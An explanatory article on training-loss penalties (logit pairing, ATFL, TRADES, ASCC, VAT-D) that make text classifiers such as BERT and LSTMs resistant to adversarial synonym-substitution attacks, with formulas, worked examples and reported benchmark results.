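# Consistency and sensitivity penalties as defences for text models against adversarial word changes

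## Word changes that fool text models, and what an added loss term can do

Consistency and sensitivity penalties are terms added to a text model's training loss to keep its answer steady when the wording of an input changes slightly. They are one defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model answer wrongly while keeping the same meaning for a human. Researchers first studied such inputs in image recognition, where a little noise that no viewer notices can change the label. Interest in text grew around 2018, and much of that work concerns attacks that replace words with near-synonyms.

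The usual target is a text classifier, a model that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters, toxic comment detectors, and sentiment classifiers, which label a review positive or negative. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked a sentiment classifier they had trained on IMDB film reviews. One review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the classifier labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack changed the first two uses of "terrible" to "horrific" and the third to "horrifying", as well as "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, although the new wording is if anything harsher.

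### From words to a label

A neural network calculates with numbers, so its first step is to look up each word in a table and replace it with a vector, the word embedding. In this classifier each embedding held 300 numbers. Further layers combine the vectors of all the words and end in one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities that add up to one:

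$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, the prediction depends only on the gap between the logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A confidence of 78.0% corresponds to a gap of 1.27 in favour of "negative". After the five word changes, the gap was 0.40 in favour of "positive". The changes thus shifted the gap by about 1.7, and a defence has to make this shift smaller.

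### How a word-substitution attack works

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) formally defines what the attacker may do. Each word $x_i$ of a text $X$ has a candidate set $S_{x_i}$, which contains the word itself and its permitted replacements. The attacker may change at most $m$ of the text's $L$ words, each to a member of its candidate set, and succeeds if the model gives the altered text $X'$ a different answer, so that $f(X') \neq f(X)$.

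Trying every variant is rarely possible, because the number of variants is the product of the sizes of the candidate sets (Yang, Huang and colleagues, *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, 2022). Twenty replaceable words with five options each give about 95 trillion texts. An attack therefore needs a search method. The software library *TextAttack* (2020) describes every attack by four parts: a goal (such as a wrong label), a transformation that proposes changes, constraints that rule some of them out, and the search method.

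Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the predictions and confidence scores.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes TextFooler, a black-box attack. TextFooler first ranks the words in a sentence by how far the model's score for the correct class falls when each one is deleted. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 candidate replacements with similar embeddings. It keeps only those that have the same part of speech and that leave the sentence similar in meaning, as judged by a separate sentence-encoding model. If any remaining candidate changes the predicted label, the attack chooses the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it chooses the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence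 and moves on to the next word.

Against BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, this procedure cut accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. Much of that drop depends on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. On the longer IMDB reviews, Yang and colleagues' attack fooled BERT on more than 89.7% of texts by changing 4.5 words on average, yet around most texts the great majority of random substitutions left the answer correct. Adversarial examples are thus a small share of the possible variants, and a model can cope well with accidental rewording but fail under a deliberate search. BERT was still vulnerable in a more recent test. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) measured a fall in accuracy from 91.54% to 6.59% under TextFooler on SST2, another set of sentences from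 film reviews.

Later results in the literature refer to a handful of other attacks by name:

- The genetic attack (GA) of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered texts, combines pairs of the more promising ones and swaps a further word in each result. An improved version (IGA), from *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019), can change the same position more than once.
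- PWWS, from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. It orders the swaps by how much the original word matters to the prediction and how much the best synonym lowers the probability of the right class.
- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, uses BERT's own guesses for each position as candidates, so that they fit the surrounding sentence. For sentiment tasks it filters out antonyms, since BERT does not separate them from synonyms.
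- TextBugger, from Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, chooses for each important word between four kinds of misspelling and one kind of word swap.

Genetic search needs many queries to the model. In the BERT-Attack paper's comparison on IMDB, the genetic attack used 6,493 queries per review, TextFooler 1,134 and BERT-Attack 454. Researchers still study genetic search despite this, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) evolves adversarial texts in the black-box setting.

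The misspellings in TextBugger are character-level changes that insert a space, drop or swap letters, or replace a letter with one that looks like it, as in "fo0lish". A word-based model doesn't have the misspelled word in its vocabulary, so it maps it to a single "unknown" vector and loses the information in the word. A spell checker can undo many of these edits. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes sentence-level attacks, which rephrase a whole sentence or insert a new one. A list of synonyms for each word covers neither character-level nor sentence-level changes.

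All of this assumes that the substitutions preserve meaning, and they mostly do. Volunteers who read 100 of the genetic attack's altered reviews gave the original sentiment in 92.3% of their responses. For TextFooler, people's labels for the original and altered film reviews agreed 92% of the time. On some of the remaining "adversarial examples", the model's changed prediction may be correct. In one case, Ren and colleagues changed a model's prediction from positive to negative by replacing "funny" with "laughable". WordNet lists the two as synonyms, but many readers would take "laughable" as an insult.

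### Measuring robustness

Three measures recur throughout the research. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to change the answer. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack succeeds. Texts that the model already gets wrong are normally excluded from this rate, because there is no point in attacking them.

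Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 720 of those. Clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under attack is 18% (180 out of 1,000) and the attack success rate is 80% (720 out of 900). A worse model that starts with 800 correct reviews and also ends with 180 has an attack success rate of only 77.5%. This lower rate makes it look slightly more robust, although it classifies no more reviews correctly under attack. It is safer to compare models on accuracy under attack together with clean accuracy.

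Accuracy under attack also depends on the limits placed on the attacker. In tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler left BERT with 12.5% accuracy on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) report 19.1% for the same attack, model and dataset in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, where they limited the attacker to changing 30% of the words, with 50 candidates per word and a fixed query budget. Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the limits match. High accuracy under attack also shows only that one particular search failed. Proving that no adversarial example exists would require ruling out every permitted variant.

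### Adding a term to the loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ so that a loss goes down. For a classifier the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$. The defences in question add a penalty $R$ with a weight $\lambda$, and training then minimises the average over the training texts $x$ of

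$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y) + \lambda\, R(\theta; x)$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. The classification loss is necessary because a model that gives every text the same output would reduce either kind of penalty to zero but be useless.

One choice of $R$ is a consistency term. It takes a clean text $x$ and a perturbed text $x'$ and grows with the difference between the model's outputs on the two. The difference can be a distance between logits, as in the method known as logit pairing, or a divergence between probabilities. The commonest divergence is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$:

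$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For the film review above, $p = (0.780, 0.220)$ before the attack and $q = (0.402, 0.598)$ after it. The divergence is about 0.30 from $p$ to $q$ and about 0.33 from $q$ to $p$. The measure is not symmetric, so users must pick a direction or combine the two.

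The other choice of $R$ needs no perturbed text. It penalises the size of a derivative at the clean text, meaning how fast the loss or the output changes as the input embeddings move. With the loss this is the length of a gradient. With all the outputs it is the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output $F_k$ with respect to every input number $x_i$:

$$J_{ki} = \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i}$$

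If each word is represented by 300 numbers, a 100-word review has 30,000 inputs, so the Jacobian of a two-class model has 2 rows and 30,000 columns. Fisher information also measures sensitivity to the inputs, but for the predicted distribution as a whole.

The two choices are closely related. If the embeddings shift by a small amount $\delta$, the outputs change by approximately $J\delta$, so a small Jacobian implies a small difference between the outputs on the pair. Attackers use the same approximation. In *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) built a white-box attack that estimates the effect of replacing a word $w$ with $\hat{w}$ as $(\hat{w} - w) \cdot \nabla_w \mathcal{L}$, the shift in the embedding multiplied by the gradient of the loss. This product is at most the length of the shift times the length of the gradient, and a gradient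 penalty reduces the length of the gradient. The estimate is accurate only if the loss is nearly linear between the two words, which may not be true for a distant replacement.

Both penalties differ from plain adversarial training, which puts perturbed texts into training with the correct label. Its objective, which came from work on images, is

$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}(\theta; x', y)$$

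where $\alpha$ sets the balance between clean and perturbed texts. Nothing in this formula compares the two outputs with each other. Take a news article about world politics to which the model gives the right topic with probability 0.70, before and after a word swap. Before the swap it puts 0.28 on sport and 0.01 on business, and afterwards the reverse. The cross-entropy is 0.36 both times, so adversarial training registers no change at all, while the KL divergence is 0.90. If training could push the probability of the right class all the way to one on both texts, the difference would disappear, but in practice it stops short of that. A consistency term also needs no label, since it refers only to the model's own outputs.

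Early attempts to train on adversarial texts were discouraging. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to their training set and saw no gain in robustness on the test set, even though the new model classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly. Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's output to their training data and raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to slow attacks. They argue that adversarial training needs many new examples generated against the current model, which the older attacks could not produce fast enough. Their own defence generates examples during training and adds a logit-difference penalty to the adversarial training loss.

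### Why text is harder than images

Gradient methods suit images because pixel values are continuous. An attacker can slightly change thousands of pixels at once in the direction that raises the loss, and the picture still looks unchanged. Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot move one per cent of the way from "terrible" to "horrific", and a reader can see every change. The attacker can compute a gradient with respect to the embeddings instead, but Ren and colleagues note that a shifted embedding is hard to map back to a valid word.

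Distance in embedding space is also a poor guide to meaning. TextBugger reports that in some embeddings the nearest neighbour of "worst" can be "better". Several attacks therefore draw their candidates from word vectors that other researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The model under attack generally has its own embeddings, without that adjustment, so two words that are neighbours in the attacker's vectors can be far apart in the model's.

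A derivative penalty controls the model's behaviour near a clean text, but a real synonym may lie well outside that region. Wang and Lin observe that researchers often blame this mismatch for the limited success of defences trained on small embedding shifts. A consistency term on actual word swaps avoids the problem because it measures the change in output however far the new word lies from the old. But it does so only for swaps in the candidate set used during training, and a defender cannot control which synonyms an attacker will choose. For that reason, Li and colleagues gave no defence in their comparison access to the attackers' synonym sets.

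## Matching predictions on a text and its word-substituted version

Consistency terms on word swaps and adversarial training both need perturbed texts made against the current model, and most word-substitution attacks are too slow to supply them. Wang and colleagues found that the PWWS attack took almost eight hours to attack 200 news articles on an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, while the training set contained 120,000 articles. Their own attack, the Fast Gradient Projection Method (FGPM), took 29 seconds for the same task. They used it in a defence called ATFL (Adversarial Training with FGPM enhanced by Logit pairing), which combines adversarial training with a consistency term on the logits.

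### How FGPM picks the swaps

FGPM first needs a candidate set for every word in the text. It takes these from GloVe, a widely used collection of pre-trained word embeddings, after counter-fitting, the adjustment that separates synonyms from antonyms. The candidate set of a word $w$ contains every dictionary word $\hat{w}$ within a fixed distance $\delta$:

$$S(w, \delta) = \{\hat{w} : \|\hat{w} - w\|_2 \le \delta\}, \qquad \delta = 0.5$$

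The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all words at once.
2. For each word, score every candidate by $(\hat{w} - w) \cdot \nabla_w \mathcal{L}$ and keep the one with the highest score.
3. Compare these best candidates across the whole text and make the one swap that scores highest.
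4. Stop if the model's answer is now wrong. Otherwise return to step 1 with the altered text.

The score is the gradient's length multiplied by the distance the swap moves the embedding in the gradient's direction. If the gradient has length 3, a candidate 0.5 away at a right angle to the gradient scores zero, while one 0.2 away in the gradient's direction scores 0.6. FGPM would choose the nearer word because its higher score means a larger estimated increase in the loss.

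FGPM may change up to 25% of the words. It can change the same position more than once, but the new word always comes from the original word's candidate set, so the meaning can't drift further with each round. Older attacks try every candidate at every position in each round, which explains most of the difference in speed.

FGPM is fast without being much weaker than other attacks. Against a normally trained AG News classifier, it cut accuracy from 87.5% to 37.5%, the same drop as PWWS. The genetic attack IGA cut accuracy to 30.0%, but took on average 970 times as long as FGPM across all the tests.

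Some of the swaps are poor. In one question about studying, FGPM changed "high school student" to "high school schoolchildren" and, against another model, "time management" to "time governance". Such pairs probably do little harm when the task is to identify a text's topic, but they matter more when the answer depends on small differences in meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, judged that 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning.

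### The ATFL loss in numbers

For a clean text $x$ with label $y$ and the perturbed text $x'$ that FGPM makes from it, the ATFL loss is

$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}(\theta; x', y) + \lambda\, \|z(x) - z(x')\|$$

where $z(x)$ is the vector of logits. The first two terms are ordinary adversarial training. The third is the consistency term, called logit pairing. Wang and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ to 0.5 without tuning them.

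A two-class model might give the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean text and 0.6 on the perturbed text. In this example, the two logits are symmetric about zero and the distance between logit vectors is Euclidean.

| | Clean text | Perturbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Logits | 1.10 and −1.10 | 0.20 and −0.20 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.511 |

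The predicted label has not changed, so an attack would count this as a failure. The loss still registers the swap. Each logit has moved by about 0.90, which gives a Euclidean distance of 1.27, and the total is

$$0.5 \times 0.105 + 0.5 \times 0.511 + 0.5 \times 1.27 \approx 0.94$$

Logit pairing supplies 0.63 of this, about twice as much as the two cross-entropy terms together.

Both cross-entropy terms push up the logit for the correct class, with a pull of 0.05 on the clean text and 0.20 on the perturbed one. Logit pairing adds a pull of 0.35 on each, upwards on the perturbed text and downwards on the clean text. Together, the terms make the model more confident after the swap and less confident before it. The pull from logit pairing does not weaken as the two outputs approach each other, because the formula does not square the distance between them.

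Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, introduced prediction matching for images to train a model to treat a perturbed picture of a cat as closer to its original than to a picture of any other cat. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, pairing seemed to raise accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 27.9%. However, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network trained this way and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%.

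A KL divergence between the two predictions would be the obvious alternative. In the example above it is 0.226 from clean to perturbed. It behaves differently from the logit distance in two ways, and Kannan and colleagues suggest both as possible reasons why logit pairing did better in their tests on handwritten digits:

- The KL divergence ignores any constant added to all the logits, since softmax does too. If both logits of the perturbed text rose by 1, the probabilities and the divergence would stay the same, but the logit distance would grow from 1.27 to 1.90.
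- The KL divergence fades when both predictions are confident. With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99 for the correct class it is only about 0.007, whereas the logit distance is 1.63, more than in the original example.

A weakness of the logit distance is that a model can halve it by halving all its logits, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, including the wrong ones. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) therefore treats adversarial logit pairing as partly a limit on the size of the logits. It also argues that pairing makes sense only together with the cross-entropy on the perturbed input, which already pushes the correct logit up and the others down. The results on text fit this argument rather well.

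### How ATFL performed

Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier: a convolutional network (CNN), which looks at runs of three to five neighbouring words, an LSTM, and a Bi-LSTM, which reads the text in both directions. They used AG News, DBPedia, which has 14 categories of encyclopaedia entry, and Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topics and 1.4 million training questions. Because the older attacks are slow, they attacked 200 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. Each text therefore counts for half a percentage point, and differences of two or three points could be chance.

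ATFL raised the CNN's accuracy under PWWS from 37.5% to 88.0% on AG News, from 55.5% to 98.0% on DBPedia and from 5.5% to 62.5% on Yahoo! Answers. Clean accuracy on the full test sets fell by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

Two other defences came close to ATFL in some settings. The synonym encoding method (SEM) maps all synonyms to the same code before the text enters the model. On AG News it reached 80.5% with the CNN and matched ATFL's 87.5% with the Bi-LSTM. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes limits on the model's output over all permitted swaps and trains on those limits. It reached 86.0% with the CNN but trained badly on the other two architectures. On Yahoo! Answers, for example, the LSTM's clean accuracy fell from 75.1% to 51.2%.

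ATFL also helped against adversarial examples made for a different model. On AG News texts that PWWS had altered to fool a normally trained CNN, a normally trained LSTM was 70.5% accurate, while an LSTM trained with ATFL was 90.5% accurate.

On AG News, the protected CNN classified 178 of the 200 texts correctly without an attack and 176 under each of the five attacks. This is close to complete protection, but the attacks resembled the training. FGPM itself was one of the five, and its distance limit of 0.5 comes from the paper that introduced IGA. A later section covers a harder test, attacks whose candidate sets the defender does not know.

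### Which part of the loss does the work?

Wang and colleagues used AG News to test some of the other losses that image researchers had proposed, with FGPM generating the perturbed texts.

Clean logit pairing, also from Kannan and colleagues, compares each input with another clean input picked at random, usually from a different class. They intended it as a control and were surprised when it seemed to help. But Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues later found in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) that on images it only makes gradient-based attacks harder to run.

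*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a training loss with two terms. Only the first uses the label, and it applies to the clean input. The second keeps the model's output on the perturbed input close to its output on the clean one. Zhang and colleagues derived the loss by separating errors under attack into inputs that the model gets wrong even without an attack and inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to change the predicted class.

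*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduces MMA, which aims to increase the distance from each training input to the decision boundary and adapts the perturbation size to each input. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) introduces MART, which starts from the observation that adversarial examples are defined only for inputs the model classifies correctly.

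The appendix to the ATFL paper gives the formula for each loss in the text version. The table describes these losses and shows percentage accuracy under PWWS.

| Training | Loss as used on text | CNN | LSTM | Bi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Cross-entropy on clean text | 37.5 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial | Cross-entropy on clean and perturbed text | 77.0 | 84.0 | 86.5 |
| Adversarial logit pairing (ATFL) | The same, plus logit distance between the two | 88.0 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
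| TRADES | Cross-entropy on clean text, plus logit distance to perturbed text | 33.5 | 32.0 | 30.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | Cross-entropy on clean text, plus logit distance to a random clean text | 38.5 | 46.5 | 52.0 |
| MMA | Cross-entropy on perturbed text if the model gets the clean text right, otherwise on clean text | 70.5 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| MART | Stricter cross-entropy on perturbed text, plus weighted KL divergence | 73.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 |

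Most of the improvement comes from plain adversarial training. Earlier attempts at such training gave weak results, and the improvement here supports the view of Wang and colleagues that those attempts had too few fresh examples. Logit pairing then adds 11 points for the CNN, 4 for the LSTM and 1 for the Bi-LSTM. The Bi-LSTM's gain is only two texts out of 200, but it had little left to gain, since PWWS reduced its accuracy only from 89.5% to 86.5% with adversarial training alone. Under the weakest of the five attacks, the Bi-LSTM was half a point more accurate without pairing.

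For the CNN, the exact weight of the pairing term hardly matters. With $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy under PWWS stayed between 85.5% and 88.0%, with no clear trend. Even the smallest weight gave accuracy well above the 77.0% reached without pairing.

The failures are harder to interpret. TRADES and clean logit pairing left the models about as vulnerable as normal training did, or only somewhat less so. They are the only two of these losses without a labelled term on the perturbed text. MMA and MART have one, and they end up a few points below plain adversarial training. One possible explanation is that a consistency term can't protect a text model unless the model is also trained on the correct label for the perturbed text.

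The details of the TRADES run make this less certain. Its formula is the ATFL loss with $\alpha = 1$. The same appendix reports that the CNN trained with ATFL at $\alpha = 0.9$, where the labelled term on the perturbed text has a weight of only 0.1, was 86.0% accurate under PWWS. Removing that term would have to lower accuracy to 33.5%. Perhaps a small labelled signal is indispensable, but so large a drop could also mean that the two runs differed in some way that the formulas do not show.

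The text version also differs from the original method. Zhang and colleagues measure the difference between the two outputs with a cross-entropy on probabilities, and they search for the perturbation that maximises this difference. The text version uses the logit distance, and FGPM is designed to look for swaps that raise the labelled loss. The weight may also have been too low. Zhang and colleagues recommend a weight between 1 and 10, and on a set of small colour photographs, their accuracy under attack was 26.5% with a weight of 0.1 and 50.6% with a weight of 5. However, a low weight alone would normally give partial protection, and the text models got almost none.

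Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. If training had merely made FGPM's gradient estimates misleading, FGPM, which supplied the training pairs, should have failed against the trained CNN. Instead, it cut the CNN's accuracy to 40.0%.

Clean logit pairing is easier to explain. It never shows the model a perturbed text, and it pulls together the logits of unrelated articles, such as one on football and one on share prices. The easiest way for a model to achieve this is to make all its logits smaller. Kannan and colleagues got their best results when they also added random noise to the images, but the formula for text has no such step. The Bi-LSTM's gain also depends on the attack. Under IGA, its accuracy was 34.5% with clean logit pairing and 25.5% with normal training.

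MART contains a consistency term, but multiplies it by one minus the probability of the correct class on the clean text. In the worked example, this weighting reduces a divergence of 0.226 to 0.023. On texts the model classifies correctly with high confidence, MART therefore trains almost entirely on the perturbed version. MMA does the same for every text the model classifies correctly.

### Training on mixtures of synonyms

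A second defence, ASCC-defense (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination), shows that a TRADES-type loss can work on text after all. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) present it in *Towards Robustness against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. The loss uses the label only for the clean text, and a KL divergence term penalises differences between the prediction under perturbation and the clean prediction.

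FGPM has to jump from one word to another. ASCC instead lets the embedding move continuously within the region that the synonyms span. Let word $x_i$ have $T$ permitted replacements $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{iT}$, including itself, with embeddings $v(s_{ij})$. A perturbed embedding is any weighted average of these:

$$\hat{v}(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\, v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij} = 1$$

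The set of all such averages is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every replacement (a triangle if there are three words).

Earlier defences used simpler shapes. A ball of fixed radius around the original word may leave out some synonyms and include a lot of empty space. The smallest box with sides along the axes contains all the synonyms, but also much space that does not lie between them. If three words sit at the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the triangle they form fills half of the box. In three dimensions, the corresponding shape with four words fills a sixth, and word embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Training against the whole box is therefore partly wasted on perturbations that no word swap could produce.

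To find the worst mixture, ASCC computes the weights as a softmax of unrestricted numbers. Any values of these numbers give valid weights, so an ordinary gradient method can adjust them while the mixture stays in the hull. Dong and colleagues run ten gradient steps for each batch of texts, changing all the words at once.

The worst point in the hull will often be a blend of several words, and an attacker can't type a blend. ASCC therefore charges the search for the entropy of the weights:

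$$\mathcal{H}(w_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij} \log w_{ij}$$

The entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and 1.79, the maximum for six words, when all six have equal weight. Subtracting the entropy from the search objective draws each mixture towards a real word. Dong and colleagues call this the sparsity term.

For a text of $L$ words, the full objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_w \; \Big[ \mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(\hat{x})\big) - \frac{\gamma}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathcal{H}(w_i) \Big]$$

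with $\beta = 4$ and $\gamma = 10$. Here $p(x)$ is the prediction on the clean text, $p(\hat{x})$ is the prediction on the mixture, and $\theta$ includes the word embeddings as well as the rest of the model. The mixture weights do not affect the first term, so the search looks only for a large KL divergence at low entropy and makes no use of the label. The entropy in turn does not depend on $\theta$, so it shapes the perturbation but gives the model nothing to learn directly. With the probabilities from the worked example, the first two terms come to $0.105 + 4 \times 0.226 \approx 1.01$, of which the KL term makes up 0.91.

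Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews with the genetic attack and PWWS. For an LSTM, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Defence | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ball around each word | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| Box around the synonyms | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| Word swaps estimated from the gradient | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| ASCC | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

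They gave the KL term to all the competing methods that use adversarial training, including the ball. The ball still protected the model poorly, so the choice of perturbations clearly matters a lot. But because every version used the KL term, the comparison can't show how much that term contributes, or whether a labelled loss on the mixture would have done as well.

The sparsity term made a large difference in one case, raising a CNN's accuracy on IMDB under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%. Under the genetic attack, the gain was only about three points. Searching for word swaps worked much better than choosing them at random. Under the genetic attack on IMDB, ASCC was 46 points more accurate than a model trained on random picks from the roughly $6^{108}$ synonym combinations that an average review allows.

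The margins were smaller on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A simple model that adds up the word vectors reached 75.1% accuracy under the PWWS attack with ASCC and 72.1% with the box method. All these tests used the same published candidate sets for attack and defence, so they provide little evidence of how well the defences work against other synonyms.

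ASCC lowers clean accuracy more than ATFL did on its topic datasets. On IMDB, the LSTM lost 6 points and BERT lost almost 15, falling from 92.2% to 77.5%, while BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often a deployed model would face an attack. The search also adds computing time. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022) classes both ATFL and ASCC as adversarial training and points out that methods that generate no adversarial examples during training are easier to extend to large models and datasets.

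Much of the protection appears to come from the word embeddings. Every mixture contains the vectors of all the synonyms, so each training step adjusts all of them together. Dong and colleagues froze the embeddings from a trained ASCC model and trained a new LSTM on them with no other defence. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with ordinary GloVe vectors.

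These results weaken the broader conclusion Wang and colleagues drew from their comparison, that losses such as TRADES do not carry over from images to text. ASCC differs from their TRADES run in its measure of difference, its weight, its search and its treatment of the embeddings. Nobody has varied these one at a time in the two experiments, so it is unclear which of them explains the different results.

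### Choosing swaps without a label

ASCC's search needs no label, but its perturbed inputs are points in embedding space. *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation* (Park, Kim and Kang, 2022) introduces VAT-D, which also searches without labels but substitutes actual words. It looks for the replacements that most change the model's prediction, whatever the correct answer is. It can therefore learn from unlabelled texts, which are usually far more plentiful than labelled ones.

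VAT-D works on tokens, the words and word fragments into which models such as BERT divide a text. It picks a quarter of the positions at random, and a separate language model predicts the ten most likely tokens for each. VAT-D scores these candidates as FGPM does and replaces the tokens at all the chosen positions at once. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the labelled texts plus, with equal weight, a KL divergence between the predictions before and after the swaps.

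The gradient poses a problem that FGPM doesn't have. FGPM follows the gradient of the labelled loss, which is rarely zero. The KL divergence is at its minimum when the two predictions are equal, so its gradient at the clean text is zero. Every candidate would get the same score. TRADES avoids the problem by starting its search from a slightly noisy copy of the image. Park and colleagues instead sharpen the prediction on the clean text, which makes high probabilities higher and low ones lower:

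$$p^{\text{sharp}}_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. With $T = 0.5$, which they used for topic classification, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.988, 0.012). The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the first logit is the current probability minus the target probability. Without sharpening it is $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$, and with sharpening it is $0.9 - 0.988 = -0.088$. The nonzero derivative gives the search a direction, so it favours tokens that lower the score of the leading class, in effect using the model's own best guess as the label.

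The sharpened prediction also serves as the target in training. In the worked example, this raises the divergence from 0.226 to about 0.45 and trains the model to be more confident on the perturbed text than it was on the clean text. Logit pairing does nearly the opposite, since it lowers the model's confidence on the clean text. When the model's best guess is wrong, training on the sharpened prediction risks making it more confident in the wrong label.

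Park and colleagues mainly tested whether VAT-D helps when labels are scarce. With ten labelled articles per topic on AG News, BERT reached 79.4% accuracy with normal training and 86.2% with VAT-D. Virtual adversarial training on the embeddings (covered in a later section) reached 82.3%. With 2,500 labelled articles per topic, VAT-D's advantage over normal training shrank to 0.7 points. With ten labels per topic, VAT-D's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 83.8% when Park and colleagues picked tokens at random from the same ten candidates, and to 83.2% when they always took the most likely token.

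These figures are for unaltered texts. The nearest thing to a robustness test was Adversarial NLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool strong language models. VAT-D raised the test accuracy of RoBERTa-Large, a bigger relative of BERT, on this collection from 49.7% to 57.4%. However, these pairs are difficult in many ways unrelated to synonyms, and the paper does not measure accuracy under a word-substitution attack, so its support for VAT-D as a defence against such attacks is indirect. Training with VAT-D took about 2.5 times as long as normal, compared with 1.7 times for simpler ways of rewording the texts.

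A language model's most likely tokens are not always synonyms, because it proposes whatever fits the sentence. VAT-D changed an album "released in 1990" to one "published mid 1989", and the "Indonesian embassy" in Paris to the "Jakarta embassy". Both changes preserve the topic, so the consistency term still correctly trains the model to keep its prediction. In a task that depends on facts, the term would train the model to ignore a changed date. Park and colleagues note that such tasks would need further filters to protect names and other specific details.

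## Matching internal representations and the weight given to words

The consistency terms described so far compare a model's outputs on two texts, so they miss differences in how the model reached those outputs. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, give the example of a classifier that labels both a film review and its altered copy positive, but relies on the word "clever" in the original and the neutral word "cinema" in the copy. Because the outputs agree, a logit distance or KL divergence would be close to zero, but a later attack can still exploit the difference. When "pesky" replaces "dull" in a negative review, the classifier gives the new word too little weight, relies on "cinema" again and gets the label wrong.

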